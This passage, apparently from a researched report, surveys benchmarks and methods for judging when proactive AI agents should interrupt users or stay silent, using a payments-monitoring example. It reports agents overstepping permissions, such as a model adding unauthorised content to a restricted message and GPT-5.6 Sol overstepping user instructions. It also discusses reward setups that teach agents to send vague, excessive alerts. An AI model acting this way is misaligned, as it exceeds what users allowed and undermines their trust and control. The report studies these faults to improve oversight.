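Among the well-timed responses that the annotators still rejected, about half of the alerts gave too little help to be useful, and 76% of the actions went too far. In one family scenario, the agent had permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. This was overreach, although the additions may well have made the message clearer.

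The annotators were not the people being interrupted. Only one annotator judged each response, and their taste in assistants may differ from the owner's. The simulation also restarts at every test moment, so it doesn't capture any annoyance that builds up over repeated alerts.

### Tests in which models look too passive

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Lu and colleagues' ProactiveBench, found nearly the opposite. It tested 16 models at 624 points in written conversations where a good assistant could add something the user hadn't asked for. In one conversation, a user finishes planning an event and mentions loading the car the next day. A useful reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first. The models were poor at this kind of help once the user had signalled that the task was finished. The best, GPT-5.5,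 gave it 37% of the time, and 14 of the 16 gave it less than 20% of the time.

People seem to want such additions. When one model wrote replies with and without these criteria in view, raters who had a preference chose the more forthcoming reply in 80% of 144 comparisons.

*π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a vague request and measures the share of the user's unstated needs that the agents meet or ask about before the user has to explain them. GPT-5.4 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5%.

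Neither benchmark has cases where the right response is to add nothing, so neither can show whether a model adds too much. Chat users are also already reading a reply, and one more sentence takes them a few seconds to read, while an unprompted alert may wake them up. The same model could plausibly be too reserved in a chat and too eager when monitoring in the background.

In *PROEVENT*, a calendar benchmark by Li, Pan and Wang (2026), models had to keep a user's calendar up to date from incoming chat messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 made changes in 96.5% of the steps that needed none and missed 21.9% of the steps that did need one. People doing the same task made no needless changes and missed 1.6% of the steps that needed one. GPT-5.1 made fewer needless changes, in 24% of steps, but it tended to overlook implied instructions, such as a suggestion to invite the same people as before. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2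 to consider first whether any response was necessary cut its needless changes by more than half.

### Comparing the benchmarks

None of these benchmarks assigns weights to misses and false alarms, which Fu and colleagues did for PRISM. Some report the two kinds of error separately, so developers can at least apply their own weights.

| Benchmark | Who decides what was right | Share of no-action cases | How it scores misses and false alarms | Main result |
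|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelBench | Scripted events | 20% | Both count as a failed task | 46–75% of tasks completed |
| KnowU-Bench | Rules based on invented users' habits | Not stated | Separate rates for acting and staying silent | Most of Sonnet 4.6's failures are unwarranted interventions |
| ProAgentBench | Users, by when they sought AI help | About half | Precision, recall and F1 | High recall, but nearly half of offers mistimed |
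| ProVoice-Bench | Scenarios written by a language model | About half | Separate rates | Widespread over-triggering |
| PITCH | The people in the conversation | 4% of judgments | Early and late messages counted separately | 46% of live messages too early |
| HALO | Trained annotators | Not stated | Separate labels for each fault | 61% of rejected responses too early or excessive |
| ProEvent | Scripted events | Not stated | Separate rates | Models change calendars needlessly |
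| ProactBench | A language model applying fixed criteria | None | Only missed chances to help count | Models add little after a task ends |
| π-Bench | Expert-written needs and a simulated user | None | Only unmet needs count | Best model handles 67% of needs unprompted |

In tests where silence is reasonably often the right choice, models mostly lean towards intervening. This holds for real work logs, synthetic recordings and invented lives, and for models from several companies, so it is unlikely to be caused by one particular design. There are clear exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-397B on the simulated phone. The whistleblowing tests described earlier also suggest that a developer can change a model's behaviour a lot with a sentence or two of instructions.

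The evidence is weakest for what matters most to the invoice agent's owner, which is long-term monitoring where problems are rare. In these tests, help is needed often, in some of them about half the time, and nobody uses the agent for as long as a month. A model that speaks up too early in a group chat might do well at monitoring payments, where deadlines are fixed, or it might call the owner needlessly every night.

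The nine benchmarks also leave out the strongest current models: Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched its dots with. The newest models they include are Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, all in HALO. GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped users' instructions in OpenAI's own coding tests, appears only in PITCH, which measures timing and gives the model no chance to overstep. None of the researchers tested dots or Muse as finished products, with the permission checks and notification settings that determine which of the model's mistakes reach the user.

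## How to train and test this judgment

A developer can train an agent to step in at better moments by showing it examples of good and bad decisions. Daily use produces plenty of decisions, but for most of them there is no record of whether the agent chose well. Owners usually react to an alert in some way, but when the agent stays silent, they don't know there was anything to react to.

The invented agent from the first section watched 10,000 events, 100 of them real problems. It raised 585 alerts, so its developer could collect up to 585 reactions. It stayed silent on the other 9,415 events, ten of which were real problems, and nothing in the data distinguishes those ten misses from the 9,405 correct silences. A developer who counts every silence without a complaint as correct will train the agent to repeat its misses.

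If an agent wrongly learns to ignore something, the mistake is hard to correct. Suppose an owner dismisses three alerts about one supplier and the agent stops raising them. The owner then gets no more alerts about that supplier, and so can't correct the agent by responding to them.

### What a dismissal means

The reactions that do arrive are ambiguous. An owner who swipes away an alert about new bank details could have any of these reasons.

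| Why the owner dismissed it | What the agent should change |
|---|---|
| The details were genuine | Ask for stronger evidence next time |
| The alert came during a meeting | Send the same alert at a better moment |
| The supplier had already phoned about the change | Look for signs that the owner knows |
| The owner meant to deal with it later | Nothing, except perhaps remind them |

Doctors' overrides of drug alerts were ambiguous in the same way. Tang and colleagues' survey of proactive service agents lists other reactions that a system can record, including ignoring a message, correcting it and undoing an action. An undo is more specific than a dismissal. If the owner releases a held payment after a minute, the hold was probably unnecessary, though the owner may still have been glad of the call. A developer could also have the system ask for a reason that the owner can give with a single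 tap, but only after perhaps one dismissal in ten, since the question is itself an interruption.

Using the owner's reactions as a training reward causes further problems. Suppose the agent gets a point whenever the owner opens an alert and loses nothing when the owner doesn't. Silence never gets a point, so the best strategy is to send alerts about everything. The agent will also learn to be vague. "Something is wrong with a payment" gets more taps than a message that shows the amount, both account numbers and the deadline on the locked screen, even though the second message is far more useful.

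Now suppose the agent also loses a point for each dismissal. It should then speak only when the owner is more likely than not to accept the alert. If an invoice has a 10% chance of being forged, the agent will probably say nothing, although the earlier cost calculation justified a call at 0.08%. To train the agent to use that lower threshold, the developer would have to make the reward for a correct alert about 1,200 times the penalty for a false alarm. That ratio suits a $20,000 invoice but not a $20 one, and it makes learning erratic because nearly all the reward comes from a handful of events. Fu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by separating the decision to speak from the model that writes the suggestions, so a developer can adjust when the agent speaks without retraining that model.

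### No agreed outcome to train on

In *When Should the Agent Speak?* (2026), a survey of assistants on smart glasses, headsets and computers, Tao An argues that the field can't yet train this judgment properly because it has no agreed measure of success. The survey starts from the same kind of rule as the earlier cost calculations. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers rigorously studied the burden of interruptions, but their software couldn't do much once it had interrupted someone. Since 2024 they have had capable agents, but recent papers each measure only part of that burden, such as false alarms or mental effort, and hardly cite the older work.

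A general-purpose assistant lacks the validated short-term measures of success that mobile health apps have. An app that encourages people to walk can count their steps in the next half hour, and researchers have checked that such measures are worth improving. When an assistant mentions a cheaper flight during a meeting, no sensor records whether the person is better off. A developer can still invent a reward, but Tao An points out that it won't be one the field shares or has validated.

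I find this convincing for an open brief such as "look out for ways to help me", but less so for narrower jobs, which are easier to train an agent to do. For example, a forged invoice eventually comes to light, and the loss can be measured in money. Such outcomes are rare and come late, but a large supplier of agents could still learn from them.

The survey proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes interruptions. Its measures distinguished between several reference strategies on 131.5 hours of seeded labels. This is a useful first check, but it can't show that people would be better off with the highest-scoring strategy.

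### Training on labelled examples

Developers have used substitutes for a validated outcome. The most direct is to have people or models label the moments when help was needed. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called IntentFlow to follow a meeting, lecture or everyday conversation. After each new piece of text, the model stays silent, helps at once, or searches its memory of the user before deciding whether to help.

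In the first of two training stages, IntentFlow learned from 100,000 artificial examples. Language models played people in scenes based on real material from the web, and after each turn a model wrote what one of the people was probably thinking and needed. IntentFlow learned to predict both whether to help and what help to give.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a score for each. It used 2,000 real sessions, in which the people concerned, or others who knew the subject, had corrected the list of needs. Fixed rules scored the format and timing. Another language model scored whether the help matched the listed need and was plausible and necessary.

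Xie and colleagues tested the result on 100 further sessions with 3,936 turns, of which 42% called for help.

| Model | Right when help was needed | Right when it wasn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before this training | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |

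Training raised IntentFlow's average score by 25 points, but all of the gain came from speaking more. It wrongly spoke in about 15% of the turns that needed nothing, up from 11% before training. The gain is worth the extra interruptions in a conversation where people need help nearly half the time, but it would not be for a monitoring agent, which rarely encounters real problems.

The lead over Gemini 3 Flash is small, and it may partly reflect familiarity, since the test sessions came from the same collection as the training sessions. The other models were fast and inexpensive, with no special training for the task. IntentFlow's steadiness over 60 turns, or about half an hour, is more impressive, though a monitoring agent has to run for much longer. Its average fell from 86% to 82%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 86% to 71%.

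The survey's objection applies here too. Xie and colleagues' theory subtracts a penalty for each unwelcome interruption, but the closest equivalent in their training is a language model's judgment of whether the help was necessary. The training therefore improves agreement with that model's judgments, which may differ from those of the person in the meeting.

Labels can also be too strict about time. If an annotator marks 2:14 as the right moment, an agent that speaks at 2:15 gets no credit. *ProActor* describes reinforcement learning on whole windows of opportunity instead of single moments. This fits the invoice case better, since a call is useful for much of the time between 2 and 6 a.m.

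### Learning from the owner's corrections

An agent can't learn from general training that one owner hates calls about small sums. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that learns such preferences from the wearer's replies. Each time it offers help, it saves the situation, the offer and the spoken reply. A language model turns these records into written preferences, for example that the wearer doesn't want bus times at a particular stop. The system files the preferences by type of situation, merges similar ones and replaces any that conflict with a newer one.

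Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life, then watched their recordings and marked the periods when they would have accepted help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average. Adding written preferences learned from feedback cut needless offers by 5.8% and raised F1 by 5.1%. These gains are modest, but an owner can also read the preferences and delete the wrong ones.

Deleting them matters because a single remark can turn into a lasting rule. Suppose the owner mumbles "not now" when the agent calls about the invoice. The system might record that the owner doesn't want payment alerts at night. It would replace that preference if the owner contradicted it, but the owner won't know to object if the agent never calls. An agent should ask for confirmation before it saves any preference that would silence serious alerts.

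The study also shows that the labels can be unreliable. Volunteers who had not marked a reminder to stand up after sitting for a long time sometimes found it acceptable once they saw it, so not every apparent false alarm was unwelcome. F1 also did not reflect much of the annoyance. A final check in ProAgent holds back a reminder if the wearer has only glanced at something or has just received a similar one. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the number of reminders nearly doubled but F1 hardly changed.

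In *Tap-to-Adapt*, He, Liang and Liang (2026) made correcting a voice assistant as easy as tapping the screen. Five times a second, the assistant uses the last 15 seconds of sound to decide whether its user wants a reply. A tap during silence makes it speak and labels that moment as a time to speak, while a tap during speech makes it stop and labels the moment it started as a time to stay quiet. The model updates during use, giving more weight to recent examples.

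Twenty people used the assistant for 80 minutes each, and they tapped significantly less often as the session went on. It's hard to say how much of this drop came from the assistant's learning, because no one used a version that didn't learn. Participants also changed their speaking pace and pauses to suit the assistant, and some put up with bad timing instead of tapping.

He and colleagues collected 2,478 examples from participants' behaviour and expanded them to more than 17,000, partly by picking silences at random and labelling them correct unless the participant tapped soon after. This is reasonable for a voice assistant, because someone who wants a reply will notice that none came and tap within seconds. In payments monitoring, the same method would label the missed forgery as a correct silence, because the invoice agent's owner is asleep and doesn't know that the agent failed to alert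 them.

Giving more weight to recent examples also has the drawback that older ones can end up counting for very little. If each example lost 1% of its weight whenever a new one arrived, a fraud the agent caught 500 examples ago would have less than a hundredth of the weight of the latest dismissal.

### Practising in a simulation

In a simulation the designers know what happened, so they can score silences as well as alerts. Oh and colleagues built one called Proactivity-Gym, with ten scenarios that each cover 7 to 10 simulated days. Later events depend on what the agent did earlier, so a delivery, for example, can go wrong only if the agent ordered something. Each scenario comes with three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without asking. In some cases the need has already passed, and the right response is to do nothing.

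A language model writes the simulated user's replies, but fixed rules determine whether the user gives permission. So an agent can't persuade the user to approve a purchase that the user's rules forbid.

Oh and colleagues used the simulation to test agents, not to train them. Across 23 combinations of models and agent software, Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. But it put urgent work first and postponed the rest in only 52% of the cases that tested this, and the other models did so in less than 20%. Claude Opus 5 also matched the user's preferred level of intervention 52% of the time.

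A developer could also let an agent practise there for thousands of simulated weeks, but what it learned would depend on who rated it. When language models rated how trustworthy the agents were, their ratings correlated with the quality of the work (0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but depended little on whether an agent had gone further than the user wanted. An agent trained on those ratings would learn that it could overstep as long as its work was good. In the study of 30 people described earlier, by contrast, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an unwanted intervention, and rose by only 1.27 when the agent behaved well again.

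### Randomising whether to prompt

Mobile health researchers can measure the effect of a prompt with a micro-randomised trial, in which the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt at each opportunity. They then compare what people do shortly after a prompt with what the same people do when no prompt came, so the occasions without a prompt also provide evidence.

In one of the best-known examples, *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), Predrag Klasnja and colleagues followed 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, an app chose at random whether to suggest some activity. Suggestions raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, but the effect faded over time. Counting how many people opened the suggestions would not have revealed the increase in steps or its decline.

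These trials can also expose bad timing. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyses a trial of toothbrushing prompts scheduled using times the participants had given. Of 3,319 periods with a prompt, only 1,808 included any brushing. When people brushed after a prompt, the average delay was more than two hours. An owner who tells an agent to report at 8 a.m. may similarly misjudge when they will be free.

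*The CAST-framework* (2026), which sets out a similar trial for an app that discourages people from opening social media, lists four quantities that researchers should fix beforehand. For a personal agent that notices clashing appointments, they might be:

- the outcome, such as whether the owner resolves the clash within a day;
- the smallest effect worth detecting, such as a rise from 30% to 40%;
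- the number of clashes the agent is likely to find;
- the chance of an alert each time, such as 50%.

With these figures, a standard calculation shows that about 700 clashes are needed. An owner who has two a week would take nearly seven years to produce that many, but 100 such owners could produce them in about a month, or somewhat longer because each person's responses tend to be alike.

Such a trial could compare an immediate alert with a line in the next summary, or compare alerts sent at different hours of the day. It could also measure how much a needless alert weakens the response to the next one, which was only a guess in the earlier calculation.

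Developers should not randomly decide whether the AI sends an alert about something like the $20,000 invoice. Frauds are also too rare for a trial of this kind. What a developer learns from alerts about clashing appointments may only partly apply to fraud alerts, since people presumably forgive a needless call more readily when a lot of money is at stake.

### Replaying old incidents and planting new ones

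Tang and colleagues conclude that a good score on recorded data doesn't by itself predict whether an agent will help anyone in use. Recorded data is still the easiest place to start. The developer feeds the agent the records from past incidents in their original order, leaving out anything people learned later, and notes when it would have spoken. The records should also include many ordinary weeks, as cases where the right response is to do nothing.

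A replay should also score timing. *FLUID* (2026), a study of step-by-step assistance, gives credit only for help that comes between the first sign of need and the point when help stops being useful. Within that window, the amount of credit depends on when the help comes. For the invoice, a call at 2:05 a.m. should score higher than one at 5:50, when there is hardly time to stop the payment.

Few companies have enough recorded incidents to support a firm conclusion. If an agent catches nine of ten recorded frauds, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The records also contain only the frauds that somebody discovered, which may be the easier ones to catch. And if the agent would have asked the owner a question, nobody knows what the owner would have said.

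Testers can get around the shortage by planting problems, because they then know where the problems are and can count the misses. Airport security does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a similar test of a speech agent that listens to groups discussing a research paper. One participant slipped prepared errors into the conversation, and the researchers graded the agent's timing by whether it decided to step in within two turns of an error, within five, or later.

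A tester could plant 50 forged invoices among an agent's incoming mail. If the agent caught 45, its recall on similar forgeries would probably lie between 78% and 97%. That result may not hold for real fraud, because a real fraudster may be more careful than the tester, and a capable model may recognise a clumsy fake as a test. To keep the test safe, no planted invoice should be able to trigger a payment, and the alerts should go to the tester, not the owner.

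### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data, but its alerts go to a file instead of the owner. The developer can see how many alerts it would have sent in a month and check each one without disturbing anyone.

Hospitals call this a silent trial, and it has caught serious failures. *The silent trial* (Jethro Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes one such trial, of a model that used scans of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which of them had a blockage. In past data, when given one infant with a blockage and one without, the model scored the infant with the blockage higher 90% of the time. On new patients it did so only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Doctors had not seen these predictions, so none had acted on them. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for this,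 the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two further silent trials.

Live data can differ from old records even when the patients are much the same. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Erkin Ötleş and colleagues used a model to predict hospital infections in nearly 27,000 live cases. It did slightly worse than in an earlier test on stored records, mainly because the live system extracted and prepared the data differently. A payments agent could have the same problem if, for example, the test mailbox included attachments and the live connection leaves them out.

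A silent trial can't show how the owner would respond to warnings, including whether they would develop alarm fatigue or find an explanation persuasive. And if the agent detects a real forgery at 2 a.m. during it, the warning goes into a file and the firm loses $20,000. The firm should decide beforehand which warnings are serious enough to pass on during the trial, and have a person check those as they arrive.

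### Auditing the silences

Shadow mode reveals false alarms, but someone still has to look for misses among the events the agent passed over. The fairest way is to investigate a random sample of those events. The sample should come from all of them, because a record of the alerts the agent considered and withheld leaves out everything it failed to notice.

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random silences and finds no misses. If a share *m* of all silences were misses, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the miss rate among silences is below 1%. When a sample contains no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

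A limit of 1% still allows 100 misses in 10,000 silences. If only 1 event in 1,000 is a real problem, the reviewer learns almost nothing from the audit. An agent that never alerted anyone would miss every problem, yet a sample of 300 of its silences would contain no miss 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer would have to check about 30,000 silences, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

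A reviewer can find more misses by concentrating on the cases where they are likely. If 200 of the 10,000 silences involve changed bank details, the reviewer can check all 200 and take a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal kinds of problems nobody thought of.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss. A reviewer who catches only 80% of them must raise the limit from 1% to about 1.25%. Rereading the forged invoice may not help, because whatever fooled the agent can fool a person. Phoning the supplier on a known number is slower but shows whether the invoice is genuine. Bono's results with security analysts are a reason to have the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's explanation.

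### Permissions in stages

An agent that passes these tests still hasn't acted on anything real. A firm can extend the agent's permissions gradually, with people checking its decisions less as its track record grows.

Utah is trying this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

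By the same approximation, if the physician finds no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If there is none in 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. That limit may be low enough to let an AI prescribe acne creams, since most mistakes are mild and the patient can stop the treatment, but it would be too high for blood thinners.

The invoice agent could follow a similar path. At first it prepares holds for the owner to approve. Later it places them itself, and the owner reviews each one the next morning. Eventually the owner checks only a sample. The firm should count cases rather than days, because it learns very little about how the agent handles suspicious invoices from six months without one. Each step also needs the owner's explicit consent, as in Tang and colleagues' permission ledger.

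Decisions to stay silent should be reviewed in the same way. The physician in Utah has a prescription to check, but an agent that stays silent gives its owner nothing to check, and much of the harm a monitoring agent does comes from silence. In its first months, the agent could therefore list every change of bank details in a daily summary, including those it considers harmless. If the owner checks these and keeps agreeing with the agent, it can start leaving out the clearest cases.

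The record applies only to the model and instructions it was earned with. When the supplier installs a new model, the firm should replay the old incidents, plant some new ones and move the agent back a stage until the new model has its own record.
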